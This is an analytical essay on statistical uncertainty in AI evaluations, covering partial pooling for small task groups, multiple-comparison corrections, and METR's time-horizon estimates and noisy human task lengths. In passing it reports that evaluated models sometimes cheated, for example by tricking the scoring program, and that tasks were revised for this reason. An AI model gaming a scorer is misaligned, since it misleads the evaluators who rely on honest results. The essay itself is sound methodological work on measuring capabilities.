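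*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents a package for fitting hierarchical models, aimed partly at evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In its first example, which has far more data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions mostly reflects reasoning, because there are about five times as many reasoning questions, while the hierarchical model's overall estimate lies midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues also warn that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the model's intervals. Part of that gap arises because they compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which would be about twice as wide even if the uncertainty were identical.

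In NIST's report on statistical models (AI 800-3), Keller and colleagues tested a related method more broadly. They applied generalized linear mixed models, which treat question difficulties as draws from a common distribution, to 22 language models on three benchmarks. For success on new questions of the same kind, the mixed models gave estimates similar to those of simpler methods, with narrower intervals. NIST notes that these models require more assumptions about the data, although evaluators can check some of them. The results support using mixed models on whole benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence for using them on a cell with six tasks, which provides little data for checking the assumptions.

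### When a cell is unlike the rest

Partial pooling assumes that an evaluator has no reason to expect one cell to be harder than another before seeing the results. The hardest difficulty band breaks this assumption. A new domain might also break it, for example if it requires a tool that the model can't use.

Suppose the AI model's true success rate in such a cell is 2%, and it fails all six tasks. With the same common average of 70% and σ = 0.5, the pooled estimate is 52%, with a 95% interval from 32% to 71%. This interval excludes the true rate, while the Wilson interval of 0% to 39% contains it. The six failures lower the estimate only from 70% to 52% because the pooling model assigns almost no probability to a cell that far from the others, and so attributes most of the failures to chance.

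The value of σ is therefore crucial, but a few cells are not enough to estimate it well, so its prior has a large influence. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues chose a prior that puts σ below 0.2 with 95% probability, which corresponds to differences of about five percentage points between domains with success rates near 50%. With thousands of questions, the data can outweigh this prior, but an evaluator who used it for a benchmark with six tasks per cell could get a very different result. At σ = 0.1, if the model solves three of six tasks in a cell, that result gets a weight of only 1.5%, and the cell's estimate is almost entirely the average of the other cells.

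*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows how much such estimates can depend on the method. On GAIA, an ordinary linear model attributed 4% of the variation in results to differences between agents (the software that connects an AI model to its tools), while a Bayesian version attributed 47%.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by including difficulty in the model, so that the estimate for a cell with few tasks moves toward the result expected at its difficulty. This helps only if the difficulty labels predict the models' results. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found that the difficulty question writers assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for the 22 language models. Evaluators can also assume a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve, which allows a few cells to differ greatly from the rest.

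The simplest safeguard is to print the raw count and the Wilson or exact interval next to the pooled estimate. If a reader sees "0 of 6, 0–39%" beside "52%, 32–71%", it is clear that the second estimate comes mostly from other cells. Pooling is most useful for cells that resemble their neighbors. For claims about what a model can't do, the separate interval is safer. (Pooled models can even produce an estimate for a domain with no tasks, but that raises further problems.)

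### Many cells and many comparisons

In a table of 100 cells with calibrated 95% intervals, about five intervals will miss the true rate. With 20 independent cells, the chance of at least one miss is 64%. These misses matter more to a reader who scans the table for the most surprising result than to one who decided beforehand to look up one cell, because surprising results are more likely to be due to chance.

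When each difficulty band or domain has only a few tasks, chance alone can produce large differences between their scores. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30% in each of ten domains, with six tasks per domain. There is a 71% chance that it scores 0 out of 6 in at least one of them. Someone who looks only at the scores may conclude that the model is unusually weak in that domain.

Comparing more models produces more differences that are due to chance. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 39 models for use in German public administration, on ten datasets. These models form 741 pairs. If all the models were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the usual 5% level, about 37 pairs per dataset would appear to differ.

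One remedy is to widen every interval so that all of them are right at once with 95% probability. For 20 cells, the Bonferroni method gives each cell a 99.75% interval. The exact interval for 0 successes in 6 tasks then runs from 0% to 67%. The extra width is a serious drawback in cells that already have wide intervals, so the method is only worth using if the conclusion depends on every cell being right.

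The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the differences that an evaluator declares real. The evaluator ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the first k differences real. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how conditions such as web search affect models' answers, applies this correction to its main tests. It labels the analyses of individual benchmarks exploratory and gives their p-values uncorrected. Evaluators writing a capability report could similarly name in advance the few cells that bear on a decision, correct the p-values for those cells, and present the other results as differences to test further.

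Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no such adjustment because it estimates everything at once. This is partly right. In the example with ten equally hard domains, the model would probably estimate little real spread between domains and correctly pull the 0 out of 6 back toward 30%. However, it would also pull the estimate for a domain where the AI system really is weak toward the average, so the argument depends on the assumption about how cells vary.

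They also propose calling two models equivalent when one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule fails when a difficulty band or domain has few tasks. If one model solves 300 of 500 tasks, its Wilson interval is 56% to 64%. If another solves 3 of 6, its interval is 19% to 81%. The two would count as equivalent under this rule, even though the second model's true rate could be 30 points lower than the first's, or 15 points higher.

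For two models that attempt the same tasks, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an interval for the difference between their scores, in which shared noise cancels, but this can't make up for a lack of tasks. Suppose one model solves four of six tasks and another solves only two, both among those four. Their results differ on only two tasks. If either model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those, the first would solve both 25% of the time.

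### How recent benchmarks treat small groups

Three benchmarks illustrate different ways of handling groups too small for a precise score.

*QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a test of quantitative finance, uses different interval methods for large and small groups of tasks. It uses the textbook formula for 660 knowledge questions and 855 reasoning problems, and Wilson intervals for 60 tasks in which a model writes a trading strategy. GPT-5 produced strategies that ran without errors on about 53% of the 60 tasks, with an interval from 40.9% to 65.4%. The interval for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 52.4% to 75.8%. Kang and colleagues give little weight to gaps of this size and emphasize much larger ones, such as that between models that never produce a working strategy and models that do so more than half the time. The intervals may still be too narrow for new tasks,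 because automated agents built 50 of the 60 tasks, partly by transforming existing strategy templates, and some tasks may therefore be closely related.

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses generated logic puzzles that vary in difficulty, length and the share of irrelevant statements, which gives 140 combinations. Kaiser and colleagues tested the more expensive models on only ten puzzles per combination. A score of 5 out of 10 has a Wilson interval from 24% to 76%, so a table of 140 such scores would be very hard to interpret. Rather than rely on individual combinations, they average each factor's scores over the other two factors and fit a regression across all the combinations. GPT-5's score of 82% at the highest difficulty comes from 280 puzzles, which gives an interval of about 77% to 86%. The drawback is that an average over lengths can hide a sharp drop on the longest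 puzzles, and the regression can miss a combination that doesn't follow the general trend.

*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a planned translation benchmark for two Namibian languages, with 180 items set aside for the headline score. Each of 11 language features, such as negation or polite forms of address, will have about nine items in that set. The leaderboard will show each feature's score with an interval and a footnote about the small sample, but will not use these scores for headline rankings.

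Küpers estimates that with 180 items, systems whose translation scores differ by less than about 3 points often can't be distinguished. Nine items are a twentieth as many, so if scores vary about as much within each feature, the error bar is about 4.5 times as wide and the threshold rises to about 13 points. Küpers calls nine items a "working minimum" for comparing systems on a single feature, but that seems too few unless the differences are very large.

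## METR's time horizons near the top of the task suite

METR's suite of software tasks has the same shortage at the hard end, but METR fits one curve to a model's results on tasks of every length instead of scoring the longest tasks separately. It uses the curve to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Results on the many short tasks therefore inform the estimate for longer ones, which works well while a model's horizon is somewhere in the middle of the suite's range. From late 2025, the best models' horizons approached the length of the longest tasks, and the upper limits of their confidence intervals rose to several times the estimates.

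### From human working times to a horizon

The results appear on a web page, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task against the clock. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would.
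2. The AI model attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as tricking the scoring program, and correct the scores where necessary.
3. Software fits a logistic curve for each AI model, which gives its chance of success at every task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.
5. A bootstrap gives the interval. For each resample, the computer draws task families at random, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and refits the curve to get a new horizon.

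People usually make about four attempts at a task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks in the 2026 suite and used an expert's estimate for each of those instead. The tasks belong to 79 families, and METR gives tasks in large families less weight when it fits the curve.

For a task that takes people t minutes, the curve gives the success probability p through

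ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t.

Here α sets the level of the curve and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by e^β. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

h = 2^(α/β) minutes.

For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4, so the horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β). The formula closely resembles the two-parameter model in item response theory, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. Here, though, the slope is specific to the AI model rather than the task, and the difficulties come from how long people take to do the tasks.

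For example, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The two horizons are about 3.4 doublings apart, so β is ln 4 divided by 3.4, or about 0.4. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the model's odds of success by about 1.5. The curve predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

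That slope is gentle, which makes the crossing point hard to locate. Both horizons also come from the same fitted curve, so if a model gets better at very long tasks and nothing else changes, the curve becomes flatter and the model's 80% horizon can go down.

A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can still have a much higher or lower chance on individual tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

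### Why the interval stretches upward

The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes (the estimate divided by 2.7) to 20 hours 25 minutes (the estimate multiplied by 4.2). According to a note for METR by a main author of the original time-horizon work, error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction.

When METR made this estimate, its suite had 170 tasks, and only 14 took people eight hours or more. With a success rate near 40%, the standard error of the score on 14 independent tasks is 13 percentage points. The predicted drop between eight and 16 hours is ten points, so it would be hard to tell from these tasks whether success was falling in that range. By one reader's count of the results, Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours and about half of those between four and 16 hours. Success probably does not rise with task length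 in general, and with so few tasks, a reversal like this can easily happen by chance.

The arithmetic of the crossing point turns this lack of information into a lopsided interval. Suppose that the short and medium tasks fix the success rate at one hour at 71%, and that only the slope is uncertain:

| Slope β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.9 hours |
| 0.4 | 4.8 hours |
| 0.2 | 23 hours |

A slope error that divides the horizon by 1.7 in one direction multiplies it by almost five in the other. Results on the longest tasks are the main evidence about how far the curve falls, so having few long tasks leaves the slope uncertain and widens the upper side of the confidence interval most. In some bootstrap resamples, most of the long tasks happen to be ones the model solved, so the refitted curve declines slowly and reaches 50% only at a much longer task length. Very low horizons are rarer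 because the suite has plenty of tasks between a few minutes and an hour, and the model solves most of them in nearly every resample.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval around METR's time horizon widens when a model starts to solve the hardest tasks. In this respect, the time horizon is a better way to report results than a percentage score, whose error bar shrinks near the ceiling.

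The Decoder reports that METR considered the upper limit for Opus 4.5, over 20 hours, likely to be noise from limited test data. That may have been a reasonable judgement about the model, but if so, it rested on evidence from outside the test, because the test results alone could not rule out a horizon of 20 hours.

### More long tasks in January 2026

METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring had errors or models could cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new suite. The table shows the horizons and intervals for five of them, in minutes.

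| Model | 170 tasks | Upper limit ÷ estimate | 228 tasks | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 1.9 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 1.7 | 60 (32–106) | 1.8 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 1.8 | 121 (74–201) | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 2.0 | 214 (117–480) | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 4.4 | 320 (170–729) | 2.3 |

(The original interval for Opus 4.5 differs slightly from the one METR announced, probably because a bootstrap gives slightly different limits each time.)

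The extra tasks reduced uncertainty most for models with horizons near the top of the suite. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from about 21 hours to 12, while the interval for Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose horizon was only an hour, hardly changed. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since its estimate rose by 55%, closer to the end of the suite, and its upper limit rose even more.

METR says that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. The one exception in the table is GPT-4 1106, which fell to 3.6 minutes, below its old lower limit of 4.0. One miss among 14 models would not be surprising if the two suites were independent, but 155 of the original 170 tasks stayed in the suite. The intervals describe how much the estimate would change with an entirely new set of tasks, so two estimates from overlapping sets should differ by less.

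METR suspects that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Horizon estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones, so the estimated doubling time for the best models' horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 days. A bootstrap can't account for this kind of change because it only resamples tasks already in METR's suite.

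The expansion also made the top of the suite more dependent on estimated task lengths. METR had measured human times for six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, and for five of the 31 in the expanded one. The bootstrap treats every task's length as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%.

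### From 12 hours to the 16-hour notice

The improvement in precision did not last long. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, a larger ratio than Opus 4.5 had on the old suite. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks, more of their completion times are guesses, and the benchmark is nearly saturated.

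The hardest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, according to Lee. One is to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that the robot follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip. An upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice as long as these tasks take, so its exact value depends on how the fitted curve extends beyond METR's data.

In an interview with Lee, Joel Becker of METR recalled that the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours and said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to eight or 20 hours.

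The gap between Becker's 14.5 hours and Cotra's 12 probably comes from METR's 3 March 2026 correction of a mistake in the regularization of its curves, a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages large coefficients. A penalty that is too strong makes the curve too flat. For a model that solves most of the suite, the curve then crosses 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the horizon. A change of two and a half hours is small next to an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the bootstrap would not have revealed the mistake, because it repeated the same fitting procedure thousands of times.

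The upper limit of an interval is itself uncertain. Before METR moved its tests to Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the original tasks in both the old and the new software. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and its upper limit rose from 247 to 437 minutes. The tasks were the same, so the differences came from run-to-run variation and the software. Treating the upper limit as a firm bound on what a model can do may therefore mislead readers, even when the horizon is only two or three hours.

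In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its time horizons page. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports the model's horizon as roughly 16 hours. At the same time, METR added a notice to the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

The notice resembles Texas's practice of leaving the standard error blank for a perfect score on a school test. It marks where the suite's range ends, a warning that many AI evaluations lack. But a single cut-off at 16 hours is too simple, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 was well below it and the interval already extended to 66 hours. A better rule would use the interval, for example by marking any estimate whose upper limit exceeds the length of the longest tasks. That rule would have flagged Opus 4.6 in February but not Opus 4.5,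 whose upper limit was below 30 hours on both versions of the suite.

For models past the limit, METR could still report a lower bound. The interval for Opus 4.6 is good evidence that its horizon on tasks like these is longer than five hours. That may be enough for someone deciding whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

### The chart with the missing upper limit

METR's public chart plots each model's horizon against its release date, with vertical bars for the intervals. In April 2026 critics objected that the chart cut off the top of the bar for Opus 4.6. They argued that the test results were consistent with the model being as much as a year ahead of the trend, and that readers could not see this. The cut also hid that the interval extended further above the estimate than below it.

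As Lee describes, readers could see the full interval by moving the cursor over the point. But most people who see a famous chart see a copy in an article or a social media post, where they can't do this. The objection seems right, and METR could easily address it by extending the axis, or by ending the bar with an arrow and printing the limit beside it.

The critics also complained that the error bars of clearly different models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overlap. A METR researcher replied that the uncertainty comes largely from the choice of tasks, which all the models share, so the differences between models are generally significant. This answers the complaint well, because when a resample contains unusually hard tasks, both models' horizons fall and the ratio between them changes much less than either horizon. METR could publish intervals for these ratios, using the same resamples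 for both models.

This answer is weaker for the strongest models. If Opus 4.6 solves more of the long tasks than Opus 4.5, that is evidence that it is better at them. But measuring how much longer its horizon is requires tasks that the suite largely lacks, and testing both models on the same tasks doesn't make up for that. The same researcher accepted that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what METR could accurately measure with the suite, and thought the real fix was probably to present the uncertainty better.

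### What METR means by its error bars

In the note, one of the method's main authors writes that readers often overstate the precision of the horizons, and that METR intends intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.5 to be taken literally. In 2.5% of the bootstrap resamples, the tasks are hard enough that the model's horizon falls below the lower limit. The author had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

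Like the ordinary interval for a score, METR's interval applies to new tasks of the same kind, meaning tasks with the same mix of families and lengths as its suite. It does not include how much the time horizon would change if METR fitted a different curve or used tasks from another domain.

It also doesn't account for the choices behind the human times. METR leaves failed human attempts out of the average and hires skilled professionals who are not the very best in their field. According to the note, other reasonable conventions could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

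The note expresses more confidence in the long-run trend than in any single horizon. This is reasonable because the horizons since 2019 span several orders of magnitude, so a factor-of-two error in one of them barely changes a line fitted through them all. For models since 2023, METR gives a doubling time of 131 days with an interval from 107 to 161, which is far narrower in relative terms than the interval for any one model. The trend is more vulnerable to an error that affects only the newest models, whose horizons are the least reliable.

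### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

METR could shorten the upper bars again by adding tasks that the best models often fail. With a slope of 0.4, an interval of a factor of two in each direction requires a standard error of about half a doubling, or 0.2 in log-odds. A task that the model solves half the time contributes 0.25 to the test information, so METR would need nearly 100 independent tasks. The tasks can vary in length because the slope is gentle. A task four times as long as the horizon, or a quarter as long, still contributes about 85% as much as one at the horizon. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, METR would thus need about 100 tasks between four and 64 hours long. Uncertainty in the slope and similarities between tasks in the same family would raise the number.

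Lee reports that METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, four attempts at each of 100 tasks that take 20 hours would cost $400,000, and a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money, because few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for several weeks to complete a test task. METR and Epoch AI, another research group, built a set of longer programming tasks called MirrorCode, but it was less representative than METR's existing tasks, and AI models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

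Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours depends on colleagues, earlier decisions or changing goals, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained so that people and AI agents can start from the same instructions. A suite of self-contained 100-hour tasks would narrow the interval, but it might represent less of the work that takes people 100 hours.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

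The new tasks extend the range in which METR can observe both successes and failures, which is the most direct way to fix the unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Without them, a better model could only have pushed the interval's upper limit further past the end of the suite. How much the new tasks narrow the intervals depends on how many are close in length to the best models' horizons and how many are independent of each other. A few tasks of several hundred hours would barely narrow the interval for a model with a 20-hour horizon if it failed them all.

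METR also added more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment, and models did less well on them. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but METR's researchers had to score the evaluations that AI models designed. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

For long tasks that a program can score, the accuracy of the horizon estimate depends heavily on whether the task lengths are right. Even in the January suite, METR had few measured human times for the longest tasks, and timing people on still longer tasks is harder. If experts' estimates for the longest tasks are typically double the true times, a model that solves half of those tasks will appear to have a horizon about twice its true length. Adding more tasks with the same error will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

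## Errors in the difficulty scale itself

On a chart of success rate against task length, a point may be too high or too low because the evaluator had few tasks of that length. Ordinary intervals describe this error. The point may also be too far left or right because the task lengths are wrong, and METR's intervals leave this error out.

Even perfect measurements of human time would not remove all error from the difficulty scale, because tasks that take people a long time aren't always hard for AI models. A scale based on human time can therefore exaggerate or understate the differences between models.

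### How a task gets its length

The professionals METR times generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to METR, they have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they know much less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. METR therefore thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take. A two-hour task in its suite is better understood as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor.

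METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks, and these are concentrated at the top of the scale. They make up 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only about one in five of the shorter tasks.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry of METR estimated how noisy both kinds of figure are. To measure the noise in timed attempts, Barry compared different people's successful attempts at the same task. To measure the noise in expert estimates, Barry used tasks for which METR had first estimated a length and then timed people. About 80% of single attempts were within roughly three times the true length in either direction, and 80% of estimates were within four times. (The "true length" is the typical time over many such people, which the analysis itself has to estimate.)

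Barry could check estimates only for tasks that somebody had completed. METR relies on estimates partly because nobody succeeded at some tasks, and experts may be worse at judging those tasks.

Barry's statistical model treats the errors as multiplicative. The natural logarithm of a single attempt has a standard deviation of 0.78 around the logarithm of the true length, and that of an expert estimate has 1.05. Taking the geometric mean of n attempts divides 0.78 by √n. These figures give the chance that a task with a true length of two hours ends up in a difficulty band of one to four hours:

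| Source of the task's length | Standard deviation (log scale) | Chance of landing in the right band |
|---|---|---|
| Expert estimate | 1.05 | 49% |
| One timed attempt | 0.78 | 63% |
| Four timed attempts | 0.39 | 92% |

An evaluator who relies on expert estimates would put about half of these tasks in the wrong band, even though their true difficulty is in the middle of the correct one. The success rate for a band would then partly reflect tasks that belong in easier or harder bands.

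### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimated

Even if experts guess too high as often as too low, the longest estimates will tend to be too high. A suite contains many tasks of a few hours and very few of several days, so the tasks labeled 20 hours will include more eight-hour tasks with high estimates than 50-hour tasks with low ones.

The weighted average used in partial pooling gives the size of the effect. Suppose the true lengths in a suite have a median of one hour and their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two-thirds of the tasks take between 13 minutes and 4.5 hours. For an expert estimate, the weight on the task's own figure is 1.5²/(1.5² + 1.05²), or 67%. A task estimated at 20 hours has a typical true length of 20^0.67, or about 7.5 hours. If the 20 hours were instead the geometric mean of four timed attempts, the weight would be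 94% and the typical true length 16.5 hours.

METR's suite does not follow this distribution. If its designers deliberately wrote a group of very long tasks, 20-hour estimates are more believable than in the example. Experts might also tend to underestimate long projects, which would counteract the effect. But few of the longest tasks have measured times, so Barry's conclusion that most of their lengths are probably too high seems reasonable.

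Noise in the task lengths also flattens the fitted curve. Some tasks labeled as long are actually shorter, and a strong AI model solves many of them, so its success rate appears to fall more slowly as tasks get longer than it really does. For a model near the top of the suite, this makes the time horizon too long, as METR's regularization mistake did. Some tasks labeled as short are actually longer, and failures on these lower the 80% horizon.

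As a simple first check, Barry capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which Barry takes as a sign that they were not caused by wild overestimates of the longest tasks. But the cap can't correct a two-hour task labeled as six hours, and such errors also flatten the curve.

### Estimating the effect of noise by adding more

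Nobody can remove the noise from the task lengths, but it is easy to add more. Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which measures how extra noise changes a result and then follows that trend back to zero noise:

1. Start from the estimated noise in each task's length, which is larger for expert estimates than for averages of several attempts. Barry treated the shortest tasks, which METR timed in a different way, as exact.
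2. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ, as a multiple of the variance already there. At λ = 1, the total noise variance is twice the original.
3. Create 200 data sets with that much extra noise and refit the time horizon on each.
4. Repeat this for several values of λ, and fit the curve horizon(λ) = horizon(0) × e^(kλ).
5. Read the curve at λ = −1, where the total noise would be zero.

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's usual curve gives a horizon of 12 hours, which the correction reduces by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The fitted trend therefore implies that adding the same amount of noise again would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.6, to around 19 hours. When Barry left out the tasks that METR has made public, the reduction was 26%. Overall, Barry puts the reduction for METR's usual curve at 25–40%.

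The correction depends on the choice of curve. Barry published the corrected horizons and the percentage changes, from which the approximate uncorrected values in this table follow:

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | Before correction | After correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | −36% |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | −37% |
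| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | −39% |
| Logistic, same slope for every AI model | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | −6% |

The last curve changes little, probably because its slope is fitted to all the AI models together. Most of them have horizons well inside the suite's range, so the extra noise flattens Opus 4.6's curve less. After the correction, the four horizons lie within about an hour of each other, which suggests that noisy task lengths cause much of the disagreement between the curves. This agreement is weaker evidence that the true horizon is seven or eight hours, because all four corrections assume the same noise level and extrapolate in the same way.

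Barry warns against relying on the exact figures, because the method must extend a trend from data with added noise to data with less noise than anyone has observed. Even the observed part of the trend is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the lengths already contain, the 95% range of results ran from no change to a 150% increase. A more flexible curve sometimes failed to cross 50% on the noisier data, so it gave no corrected horizon. Barry could not rule out any true reduction between 0% and 60%.

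The direction of the bias is more believable than its size, because there is a clear reason why noise should lengthen the horizons of the strongest models. The noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The four corrected values in the table also lie inside the original interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these corrections.

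### Converting human time into difficulty for AI models

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data by letting the results determine the relationship. In their simpler version, the success probability p of AI model j on a task that takes people t minutes follows

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α_j − β f(log₂ t).

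Here α_j is the AI model's ability, β is a slope that all the AI models share, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's formula has log₂ t in place of f, and a separate slope for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian make f a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it never falls, so longer tasks can't become easier on average.

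All 26 AI models share the same f. In its January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR had already said that some kind of spline would be better, but that it hadn't used one partly because it wanted a method that was easy to understand. Barry later tried a separate spline for each AI model, which did not improve on the straight line. Each separate spline is fitted to only one AI model's results, while a shared spline is fitted to all of them. The shared spline predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

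A fuller version gives each task its own difficulty, which can be above or below the value expected from its length. It also accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and between runs on the same task. It estimates both the average difficulty of tasks of a given length and how much difficulty varies among them.

Between about 2 and 30 minutes, f is nearly flat. Tasks in this range are on average about equally hard for the AI models, although some take people more than ten times as long as others. Elsewhere, f is close to a straight line.

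Equal multiples of time therefore do not mean equal gains in ability. Raising the time horizon from three to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. For illustration, suppose that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.4 outside the flat stretch and by 0.04 inside it. An AI model with a five-hour horizon would then solve 79% of 30-minute tasks, compared with 50% for a model with a 30-minute horizon. A model with a 30-minute horizon would solve 53% of three-minute tasks, compared with 50% for a model with a three-minute horizon.

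A flat stretch also makes horizons hard to estimate. If difficulty barely changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small error in estimating an AI model's ability causes a large error in its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's for six AI models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. Some of their estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, which did not include uncertainty about the shape of the curve. For the strongest AI models, the straight line and the spline give nearly the same success curves.

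The flat stretch therefore matters more for comparing older models than for comparing the newest ones. But it occurs in a part of the scale where METR has many tasks and measured times, and the current suite couldn't reveal a similar one among tasks that take several days.

### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two properties that a human-time scale should have. Predictiveness means that human time predicts how hard a task is for AI models. Comparability means that human time relates to difficulty in the same way along the whole scale, so a tenfold increase in the horizon represents the same gain wherever it occurs.

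Predictiveness can be checked by comparing the success rates of two AI models with very different horizons on tasks at each of those two lengths. If the rates are close, the difference between the horizons exaggerates the difference in capability. A scale could be only moderately predictive at every length and still allow multiples of time to be compared, because a tenfold increase would represent the same modest gain everywhere. On METR's software tasks, predictiveness is strong overall but weak between two and 30 minutes, and this local weakness makes multiples of time hard to compare.

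Human time predicts difficulty for agents less well in some other kinds of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that operate a computer, estimates how long a skilled user needs for each task. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, compared with 57.4% of tasks between 30 minutes and two hours and 44.4% of those under half an hour. Tasks that are quick for a person can require an agent to read a screen accurately and respond to changes, which human time does not capture well. A difficulty band based on human time alone would combine very different tasks here, even if every time were exact.

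Evaluators can instead learn the difficulty scale from AI models' results. *BRIDGE* (2026) does this and then calibrates the scale to human completion times, so that evaluators can predict times for a new benchmark without timing people again. This would save a lot of money, and it could correctly rate a task as hard for AI models even when people finish it quickly. However, the predicted human time for such a task could be far too long. Errors in the human times used for calibration also carry over to the new benchmark.

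Evaluators can also report ability without converting it to time. After Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates for comparison, the estimates matched METR's published horizons for the leading AI models almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own time horizons were visibly further from METR's. METR's chart may therefore measure ability on the whole suite more accurately than it measures time. If so, the spacing between AI models on the chart is more trustworthy than the number of minutes beside each one. The match is partly luck, since it depends on the flat stretch being short compared with the whole range.

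### Why the trend can be sturdier than its points

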